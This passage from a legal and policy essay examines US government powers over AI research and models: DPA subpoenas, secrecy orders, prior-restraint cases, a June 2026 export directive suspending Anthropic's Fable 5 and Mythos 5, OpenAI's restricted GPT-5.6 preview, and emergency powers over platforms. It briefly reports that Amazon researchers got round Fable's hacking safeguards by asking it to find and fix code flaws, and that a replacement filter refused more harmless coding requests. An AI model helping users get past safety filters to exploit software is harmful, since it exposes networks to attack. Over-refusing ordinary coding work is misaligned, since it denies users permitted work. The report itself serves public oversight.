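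The DPA's confidentiality clause resembles the earlier promise, so a laboratory that requested confidentiality and later saw its methods published would have a good claim for compensation. The government would reply that the clause warns companies that the president can lift the protection, as the pesticide law did after 1978. But Monsanto chose to submit its data in exchange for a registration, whereas a laboratory under subpoena would have no choice and get nothing in return. The Court in *Monsanto* also held that a company cannot use the Takings Clause to stop the disclosure and should normally seek compensation afterwards. If hackers stole the methods from a government computer, the laboratory might not be compensated for a taking, because the government had not decided to disclose them.

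A demand for information can also compel speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to include certain facts about fees in their advertisements, because the information was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this lenient test to a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and abortion was plainly a controversial subject.

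In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, blocked reporting requirements in two state laws. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court held that this went beyond facts about a product and probably compelled companies to give opinions on contested subjects. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children. The court held that free speech law applied even though the assessments would have gone to the state in confidence.

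A developer could cite these decisions to challenge an order to explain how its model might endanger the public, because the answer would involve judgement. They would help much less against an order to report how many chips it was using or how often a model passed a hacking test. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to suspend a state law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI had argued that the law took its trade secrets and compelled its speech, but it had not identified the secrets specifically enough to show that the law would expose them. A company challenging a subpoena would also have to describe its secrets well enough to protect them without revealing them.

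Universities can also invoke academic freedom, which the Supreme Court treats as a special concern of the First Amendment. In *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957), the Court overturned the punishment of a Marxist economist who had refused to answer a state attorney general's questions about a university lecture. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though courts may protect commercial research less. But academic freedom does not make a university's files secret. In 1990 the Court unanimously ordered the University of Pennsylvania to give confidential peer reviews to federal officials investigating a discrimination claim.

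Limits on sharing information between agencies are weaker than a laboratory might expect. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold them from the public. Neither clearly stops the Commerce Department from passing a training method to the Pentagon for official use. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, officials at the receiving agency face the same penalties for unlawful disclosure as those at the agency that collected the information. The method would keep its legal protection, but many more people might see it. In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified records with one another more freely, as far as the law allows.

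The risk grows if the Pentagon wants its contractors to use the method, because a contractor may compete with the laboratory. Giving a contractor the method would be a disclosure outside the government, which the confidentiality clause would forbid unless the president lifted the protection. *Monsanto* suggests that the laboratory could claim compensation in that case.

### Unpublished methods at a company and a university

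Suppose two groups independently find a way to halve the computing power needed to train a frontier model. One works for a company that intends to keep the method secret, while the other works at a public university and plans to publish in six months. The Commerce Department subpoenas both under section 4555 for their code, experimental results and research notes, saying it is studying the AI industry's ability to support national defence.

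The company would struggle to argue that the method is irrelevant to such a study. If the method halves the computing needed for training, the country's existing chips can train roughly twice as many models, and a defence planner would want to know that. But a demand for every researcher's notes is very broad, and a judge might limit it to documents about the new method. The company could also object if Commerce already planned to give the method to a government laboratory. Commerce would then be using the study to acquire technology, and the company could argue that the information power does not extend that far.

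Trade secret law would give the company its strongest bargaining position, although it probably could not defeat the subpoena. The company should request confidential treatment in writing and could offer to let a few officials read the documents at its offices. A court could order similar precautions. A free speech claim would probably fail because the subpoena covers existing records, not the company's opinions. The claim would be more plausible if Commerce also required the company to write an essay on the dangers of the method.

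Documents alone might not be enough for officials to reproduce the method, because researchers often learn from failed experiments that nobody writes up. Officials might therefore also use the power to take sworn testimony. A researcher who received a subpoena could bring a lawyer and keep a record of the testimony. They would have to describe what they knew, but the section would not oblige them to help build a model with it.

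The university group could first dispute whether it belongs to the industry under study. The DPA defines the domestic industrial base as domestic sources that supply materials or services for national defence, or that the government could reasonably expect to supply them. A company that sells AI to federal agencies clearly fits this definition. A few professors and students who have never had a defence customer fit it less well, though Commerce could reply that their research may soon support companies with defence customers.

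The university's best precedent is *Dow Chemical v. Allen* (1982). Through a federal agency's hearing on herbicides, Dow obtained subpoenas for data from unfinished University of Wisconsin studies of a toxic contaminant's effects on monkeys. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the subpoenas because they would burden the researchers and threaten their academic freedom. The AI group could likewise argue that early disclosure would disrupt its experiments and might let somebody else publish first. It could add that Commerce can read the finished paper in six months.

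The precedent has limits because Dow was a private company defending its products, and the agency did not need the unfinished data for its case. A judge would probably give more weight to a request from the government, particularly if officials could not wait for the paper because they had evidence that a hostile state was close to the same discovery.

Trade secret law would help the university less than the company. The method might count as a trade secret until publication, but because the group planned to give it away, it would be hard to claim that a leak had destroyed much commercial value. The researchers could also lose credit for their discovery, which may matter more to them than money, and the Takings Clause doesn't obviously compensate them for that.

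Federal funding could weaken the university's position further. The general rules for federal grants allow the government to obtain and use data produced with its money. If a grant paid for the experiments, officials could ask for the data under the grant's terms and would not need the DPA subpoena.

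## Orders to keep research secret or withhold a model

Compelled secrecy is a legal duty to keep information from the public or from foreigners, though officials can usually still read it. It restricts a university more than having to give data to the Commerce Department, which still leaves the university free to publish its paper. A secrecy order has little effect on a company that never meant to publish its training method. It matters far more to researchers who want to publish and to developers who want to sell access to a model, and both can argue that the government is censoring them.

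### Fission research and the Atomic Energy Act

Physicists themselves started the best-known case of scientific secrecy. In early 1939 the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission, because he feared that Nazi Germany would use them to build a bomb. A French team refused and published its measurements. By 1940 more scientists agreed with him, and Mark and Scher note that Szilard may have been the first to withhold a paper, in February of that year. Probably the most important withheld result showed how few neutrons carbon absorbs, which meant that graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German scientists measured the same property incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

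Germany's own mistake caused the setback, and the Americans' silence only left it uncorrected. Silence can also alert other countries to secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme.

After the war, Congress replaced voluntary silence with a legal duty. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called restricted data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is secret without an official having to classify it, even if a private company or a university produced it.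 It stays secret until the government declassifies it. Passing it on to harm the United States or help a foreign country is a crime, and the government can ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

If an AI model worked out a weapon design from public physics, the design might well be restricted data, because the definition does not depend on where the data came from. A new method of training AI models falls outside the Act, however dangerous the models might be. Mark and Scher think Congress could use the Act as a pattern for a law on AI research, but that no existing law lets an agency classify such research. They also expect AI secrets to be harder to keep. Knowing how a bomb works is not enough to build one without materials that are very hard to get, but somebody who learns a training method may need only computers that are already on sale.

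### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can apply to any technology, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. An inventor who violates an order risks two years in prison and can lose the right to a patent. The Act lets the inventor appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation for damage caused by the order. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, many of them on inventions the government had paid for.

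In 1978 the NSA used the Act against cryptographers. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device and received an order forbidding him to discuss it. Carl Nicolai and three other inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a voice scrambler meant for ordinary telephones and radios. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew them within months.

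The NSA then tried persuasion. Its director, Bobby Inman, warned publicly that open research on codes could harm national security, and in 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers send their papers to the agency before publishing them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Authors did not have to take part and could ignore the agency's suggestions, so the scheme raised few constitutional problems but could not stop anyone determined to publish.

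An AI laboratory can stay outside the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for a patent, as companies that treat their training methods as trade secrets already do. Ordinary classification would not help the government much either. The executive order that governs it lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it, and bars them from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

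The government has more power over people who have agreed to keep secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take the profits of a book by a former CIA officer who had broken his promise to submit his writing for review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. AI researchers who accept security clearances for Pentagon work may make similar promises, which would leave them with much weaker grounds for objecting to a secrecy order about that work.

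### The hydrogen bomb article and the encryption code

Without such a promise, the government has to overcome the rule against prior restraints, which are official orders that forbid speech before it happens. The Supreme Court has presumed these orders unconstitutional since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), although it suggested in that case that a government could stop the publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime. In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Court refused by six votes to three, so the papers' classification was not enough to justify an order. Its short unsigned opinion set no detailed test, and lawyers usually take one from Justice Potter Stewart, one of the six, who would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable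 damage".

In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren found that the government had met this standard. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret files and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the information was restricted data wherever he had found it. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a country with an advanced weapons programme build the bomb sooner. He blocked publication because he reasoned that wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war, whereas wrongly blocking it would delay an article.

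The order lasted about six months. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter from a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same design, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* printed the article that November. No appeals court ruled on whether the injunction, or the born-secret rule behind it, was constitutional, so the case is weak support for a similar order about AI. It is better evidence that a court order against one author cannot stop other people from reaching the same result.

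In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a licensing rule that restricted publication of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department classed the program as a munition, so he needed a licence before he could put its source code, the text that programmers write and read, where foreigners might see it. In 1996 a district court held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 by two votes to one, because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and barred review by a judge. The court later withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing.

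### Classifying research and licensing a model

Mark and Scher use these cases to compare two policies for dangerous AI. The government could classify AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for weapons research, or it could require a licence before a developer releases a model. They conclude that classification would be much harder to defend in court than a licensing requirement.

If officials classified a paper and asked a judge to stop its publication, the judge would apply the Pentagon Papers standard, which requires the government to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The government could prove this for the hydrogen bomb partly because everyone knew what the bomb could do. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, could point to no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. A paper on a training method is also several steps from any harm,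 since somebody would have to build a model with the method, find a dangerous use for it and carry out an attack.

Courts are more willing to accept a licensing system, provided it has the kind of safeguards missing in Bernstein's case. Mark and Scher list four: clear standards for officials to apply, prompt decisions, the developer's ability to go to court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A system that applied regardless of the content of speech might not need all four.

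However, a safety test that checks for instructions on making a biological weapon depends on content, so a court could require the government to show that the licensing rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government would still find this easier to meet than the Pentagon Papers standard, because in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* the Supreme Court accepted preventing future terrorism as a compelling interest without requiring proof of an imminent attack.

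Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms but not model weights. On that view, a research paper would be well protected and the release of a model much less so. They compare AI to a skyscraper, whose architecture may express something while its foundations and lift shafts do not.

The distinction has several weaknesses, one of which Mark and Scher concede. Unlike a skyscraper's foundations, a language model is meant to produce language, so a judge may find it impossible to separate the working parts from the expressive ones. They also think that the First Amendment probably protects what people write with a model's help. If so, an order that keeps the weights from the public takes away a tool for speech, much as a ban on printing presses would. Their comparison of weights with object code is also open to doubt, because the appeals court in Bernstein's case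 expressly left the status of object code undecided, since Snuffle did not involve any. Finally, researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and as they learn to interpret those numbers, weights come closer to being a form of scientific communication.

Commerce would have very little legal power to stop the university group from publishing its method for halving the computing power needed to train a frontier model. The method is not nuclear, the researchers have not applied for a patent, and the government does not own their results. Export rules exempt research that universities carry out openly and intend to publish. Officials could ask the group to wait, or offer to fund further work on condition that it stayed secret. If the researchers refused, the government would need an injunction, and a judge would ask what irreparable damage publication would directly cause.

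The government could more easily stop a company from releasing a model built with the method, at least under the powers that Commerce claimed in June 2026.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5, the general version, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations, for defensive security work. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either version, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

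The directive did not forbid Americans to use the models. But the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before it publishes a broader rule. Those letters normally concern particular foreign customers, but the one to Anthropic covered every foreign national.

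The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick cited the risk that such services would exploit the models, a reason that matches the regulation.

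Mayer Brown doubts that either ground supports so broad an order. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also told companies, in three advisory opinions from between 2009 and 2014 that were still on its website, that letting a customer use software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no code or technology. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought Commerce lacked it. Concern about Chinese and Russian intelligence also does not obviously justify cutting off ordinary users from countries such as Canada.

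The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had described the problem only verbally. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic tested the technique and reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

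These findings come from the company under investigation, but they are specific enough for a competitor or a government tester to check. Commerce did not publish its own evidence, but Mayer Brown thinks the public record gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given the hacking abilities reported in these models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable ran on the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept ordinary customers from using those abilities.

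Commerce eased the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for official tests. The company presented these promises as an extension of earlier cooperation. They also show how much a government can obtain during licence talks without formally ordering disclosure.

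No court ruled on the directive while it was in force. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, had sued in Washington on 23 June to have it annulled, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers, according to The Next Web (2026). Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, and Bernstein faced a similar obstacle. A company in Legion's position can still argue that officials acted outside the statute or the Constitution. But once the government withdraws an order, it can usually ask a judge to dismiss the case, unless the plaintiff shows that the same thing is likely to happen again.

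If a court had treated access to Fable as protected speech, the directive would have fallen well short of the safeguards that Mark and Scher describe. Anthropic had no published standard to meet and little chance of review by a judge, and it had to prove that its product was safe before the government would lift the ban. Officials did decide fairly quickly, in 18 days. The government's best reply would be that it was regulating a hacking tool, not what anyone said with it.

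### OpenAI's limited preview

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to give the model only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

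OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and planned a general release within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change of plan "bad news". The company also wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer networks, as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

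OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order, and OpenAI described its own limits as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). The legal difference is large, because OpenAI could have refused without breaking any rule and, once it agreed, had nothing to challenge in court. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had watched the government take a competitor's newest models off the market without warning, and it is hard to know how freely any company could have refused in those circumstances.

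### The dispute over licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that these events created a licensing system that Congress never authorised. In its account, the administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. Trump's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any licensing requirement, yet within six weeks one developer had needed a government letter to put its model back on sale and another had waited for approval to launch. The institute also worries that, without public rules, an administration could secretly give one party's campaign organisation early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other's, though it does not allege that this has happened.

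Supporters of the government's actions can point to the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed to deal with new technologies that might help hostile states. They can also argue that delay would have been dangerous, because a later ban could not have undone the harm if foreign hackers had used Fable to break into power companies. Both restrictions were also short. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

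The evidence supports a brief pause better than it supports the legal form Lutnick chose. On 12 June an official could reasonably have feared that the Amazon report was the first sign of a serious failure, and it took two weeks of testing to establish how limited the problem was. But a real danger does not create legal authority, and the Supreme Court held in 1952 that President Truman needed a statute even though he had good reason to fear a steel shortage. If the Export Control Reform Act covers remote use of a model by every foreigner, it has given Commerce an unnoticed power over much of the software industry since 2018. A court might well ask for clearer wording from Congress before accepting that reading.

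The arrangement may have given companies even less protection than licensing would. An aircraft manufacturer that applies for a safety certificate knows the criteria and can appeal against a refusal, but Anthropic and OpenAI needed the government's approval without either advantage. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, adds that nobody knew who had the final say. Trump's order gave Commerce only a consultative role in designing the new tests, and Commerce then acted against Anthropic before those tests existed.

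The main critics think the government should have some power to restrict models. Anthropic said on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overrule it.

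Making rules under such a law could be slow. According to Mark and Scher, an ordinary federal rule can need up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review. A rule that took eight months could be out of date before it came into force, so they want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this procedure. The exemptions would speed up the regulator but remove some of the openness that the critics of the June directive asked for.

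The government would also need skilled testers. The Brennan Center points out that the main civilian cybersecurity agency, one of three bodies Trump's order put in charge of the new tests, had lost a third of its staff.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Two AI companies have withheld details of a discovery without any public order to do so. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies did not name the affected algorithms and will not publish their methods. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The statement mentions no secrecy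 order.

Anthropic has published some of this work. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher, and notes that neither attack affected any system in use. At the end of November the company published research on the next generation of encryption standards. The December findings, by contrast, concern algorithms that people rely on now. A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software can tell the manufacturer, wait for the repair and then publish. No single manufacturer can repair a flaw in the mathematics, and organisations all over the world will need months or years to replace the affected systems. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027.

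If the companies had wanted to publish, the government would have had a stronger case for an injunction than it would against a paper on cheaper training, because working instructions for breaking encryption could cause harm almost at once. But the companies had said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, so a judge would have had to consider whether publication would make them one. Because the companies agreed not to publish, nobody had to argue the question in court. Szilard's colleagues likewise kept their results secret before any law required it.

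The arrangement has some of the same limits as the physicists' silence. It works only while nobody else makes the discovery, and Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that laboratories in other countries are also doing this research. Foreign governments may also have learned from the warnings that there is something to find. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption in current use, and the next day Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

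The people who have to replace their systems know very little. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) describes a conflict between the NSA's urgent advice and assurances from elsewhere in the US government that there was no immediate threat. Independent cryptographers cannot settle the matter without seeing the work. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that British officials learned of the discovery through classified channels and declined to name the algorithms. They referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has reasons to keep some weaknesses secret for longer than the public might choose.

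## Emergency powers over social media platforms

A government at war may want to use social media platforms to spread its own messages, limit how far information spreads on them, or stop an enemy from using them.

TikTok had about 170 million American users in January 2025. Platforms also hold data on who their users' friends are, what they watch and often where they are. In January 2018, analysts noticed that a public map from Strava, a social network for athletes, outlined military bases in Syria and Afghanistan because soldiers had recorded their runs there. Whoever controls a platform's recommendation system can make a subject more or less visible without publishing anything. Foreign governments can also exploit platforms they do not control. Around the 2016 election, a Russian organisation posed as American activists on Facebook, which later estimated that up to 126 million people may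 have seen the posts. There is little evidence that the campaign changed many votes.

A government could respond by shutting a platform down, telling it what to carry or remove, taking its users' data or forcing its owner to sell. American law gives the government an old, untested statute for shutdowns, very little power over content, a heavily used surveillance programme for data, and a recent statute on ownership that applies only to platforms controlled by foreign adversaries.

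### Shutdowns and government control

On 16 July 1918 Congress authorised President Wilson to take over the country's telegraph and telephone systems for the rest of the First World War. He did so at the end of the month and put the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, in charge. Burleson had long wanted the Post Office to own the wires, and he soon raised the price of calls. South Dakota objected, because state regulators normally set the rates for calls within a state. In *Dakota Central Telephone v. South Dakota* (1919), the Supreme Court ruled for the government, holding that judges could not examine whether the president had good reason to use a power Congress had given him. The companies got their lines back at the end of July 1919, more than eight months after the armistice.

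For radio, Wilson already had a statute. The Radio Act of 1912 let the president close or take over stations in a war or disaster, and Opderbeck, in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, traces today's emergency power to it. Congress put a similar power into the Communications Act of 1934, in what is now section 706, and extended it to wires in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The section has three main parts:

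- During a war, the president can make carriers give priority to messages he considers essential to national defence.
- After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency, he can close radio stations or put them under a government department.
- After proclaiming a state or threat of war, he can do the same to "any facility or station for wire communication".

JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the whole section as available in wartime or a national emergency. This overstates how easily it can be used, because a hurricane or a financial crisis would not trigger the power over wires. But that power requires only a threat of war, which a president could easily have proclaimed in 2026, when American forces were fighting Iran. The 1919 ruling suggests that judges would not have second-guessed him.

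Section 706 is regularly used in its mildest form. FEMA's *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications* cites it as the basis for rules on how broadcasters and mobile networks deliver the government's emergency warnings. A president can therefore warn people of a missile or a flood on their phones without any platform's help.

Whether the power over wires covers a platform depends on how broadly a court reads the Act. The Act defines wire communication as the transmission of writing, pictures and sounds "of all kinds" by wire or cable, including services "incidental to such transmission", such as receiving, forwarding and delivering messages. Facebook's servers receive a post through a cable and deliver it to the user's friends, so a government lawyer could plausibly argue that a data centre is a facility for wire communication.

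Facebook would argue that Congress meant telegraph offices and telephone exchanges. Since 1996 the Act has also distinguished telecommunications, which carry a user's message unchanged, from information services, which store or process it. A platform is plainly an information service. No president has used section 706 to close an internet company, and after the tariff ruling of February 2026 a court might require clearer statutory language before accepting so broad a power. The section probably covers the networks that carry a platform's traffic but not the platform itself. A president who closed those networks would cut off the platform without having to show that the section covers it.

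Matthew Conaty, a doctoral candidate at the University of Pennsylvania, is more concerned about the priority power. He worries that a president could favour some channels over others and so make particular social networks harder to use, as Reissman explains in *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications*. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls the section's potential reach "far more pernicious" than a simple on-off switch. Users would notice a shutdown, but they might blame a slow feed on their own connection.

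This use of the section has become harder to defend in court. The priority power applies only to carriers, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court held that broadband companies provide an information service, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could not regulate them as carriers. The ruling was a defeat for supporters of net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike. Opderbeck had warned them that the authority they wanted for the FCC might also imply "a vast executive power to control the Internet" in an emergency, and the ruling may have weakened that power.

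Senators tried twice to update the president's emergency powers for the internet. A 2009 bill would have let the president limit or shut down internet traffic to critical networks that attackers had compromised. A bill that Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced in June 2010 would have let him declare a cyber emergency and impose protective measures on critical infrastructure for 30 days at a time. Opponents called both an internet "kill switch". The sponsors of the 2010 bill replied that section 706 already gave the president a broader and vaguer power, which their bill would make him less likely to use.

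A Senate committee approved the 2010 bill, but the full Senate never voted on it. In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off the internet during mass protests, which made any such power harder to defend in public. The sponsors' next version expressly denied the president authority to shut down the internet. Both bills failed, so a 1942 law that their sponsors had considered more dangerous remained in force.

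Later attempts to narrow section 706 have also failed. Jessica Rosenworcel, then a member of the FCC, warned in a speech that a president could use the section to stifle the web, according to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. A bill that Rep. Eshoo's office summarised in *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* would have limited shutdowns to 48 hours unless enough members of both parties in Congress agreed to extend them, and would have compensated providers and their customers. Section 706 currently promises just compensation when the government uses or controls a facility, but does not clearly promise it when the government only closes one. In GBH's *How a century old law could be used to assert presidential control* (2025), Conaty said he knew of nobody else calling for reform.

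The First Amendment would also be an obstacle to closing a platform, because a shutdown silences every user, including those who have done nothing wrong. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media because it suppressed far more lawful speech than its purpose required. A wartime president would have a more important purpose than North Carolina did, but closing a platform would exclude all of its users rather than one group.

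### Orders to carry or remove content

Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Crisis response mechanism*, creates an emergency power over platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The power applies in a crisis, even if no government has declared war or an emergency. A crisis means extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, gives armed conflict, terrorism, earthquakes and pandemics as examples.

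Suppose war breaks out on the EU's border and a large platform's feed fills with forged evacuation notices. A board of national regulators would first have to recommend action. The European Commission could then require the platform to assess whether its service was contributing significantly to the threat, to take proportionate measures if so, and to report on the results. The platform would choose the measures, which might include showing official notices at the top of the feed or limiting how quickly users can forward a post. If the Commission found the measures inadequate, it could order the platform to review them but could not choose replacements.

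A decision under Article 36 lasts at most three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more if the board recommends it. A platform that disobeys risks a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission must publish these decisions, and none is publicly known so far.

The Commission proposed the mechanism late in the negotiations on the Act, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Access Now's *Civil Society To EU* objected that the proposal would enable "far-reaching restrictions on freedom of expression". The final text addresses some of this criticism by setting a time limit and preventing the Commission from starting the process alone. But it is still vague about when a false rumour amounts to a serious threat, and a platform facing a large fine may remove more content than it needs to.

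In March 2022 the EU used sanctions law to ban the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and platforms had to block them. An EU court upheld the ban on RT's French channel that July. Article 36 is slower than such a ban and leaves more to the platform, which may help to explain why the Commission has not needed it.

An American version of Article 36 would face legal obstacles at each step. A platform could challenge even the risk assessment by citing *NetChoice v. Bonta*. Orders to rearrange a feed would conflict with *Moody v. NetChoice*, which protects a platform's choices when it enforces its own content standards.

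Orders to remove particular posts would be harder still to defend. The Supreme Court allows governments to punish incitement only if the speaker intends imminent lawless action and is likely to cause it. In 2012 it refused to create a general exception to the First Amendment for lies. Even enemy propaganda has some protection, because Americans have a right to read it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that required people to send in a card before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

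The government has more power to require labels on posts than to block them. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress require agents of foreign governments to disclose that connection on political films, partly because anyone could still show and watch the films. A label stating that a Russian agency paid for a post would add to what readers know. A platform could still object to labelling posts whose origin it could not establish.

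An order to carry a warning would be easier to justify than an order to remove a rumour, particularly if the warning was short and factual. Broadcasters already have to carry national alerts, but courts protect their speech less because, unlike platforms, they hold public licences to use scarce airwaves. Officials would probably start by asking platforms to cooperate, which is lawful as long as they persuade rather than coerce.

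### Orders to hand over users' data

The US government can obtain foreigners' messages from American platforms without an emergency. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, requires American communications companies to help intelligence agencies monitor foreigners abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the process. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, can approve these procedures for up to a year, but no judge approves the individual targets. Once the procedures are approved, the government sends companies directives that require their help.

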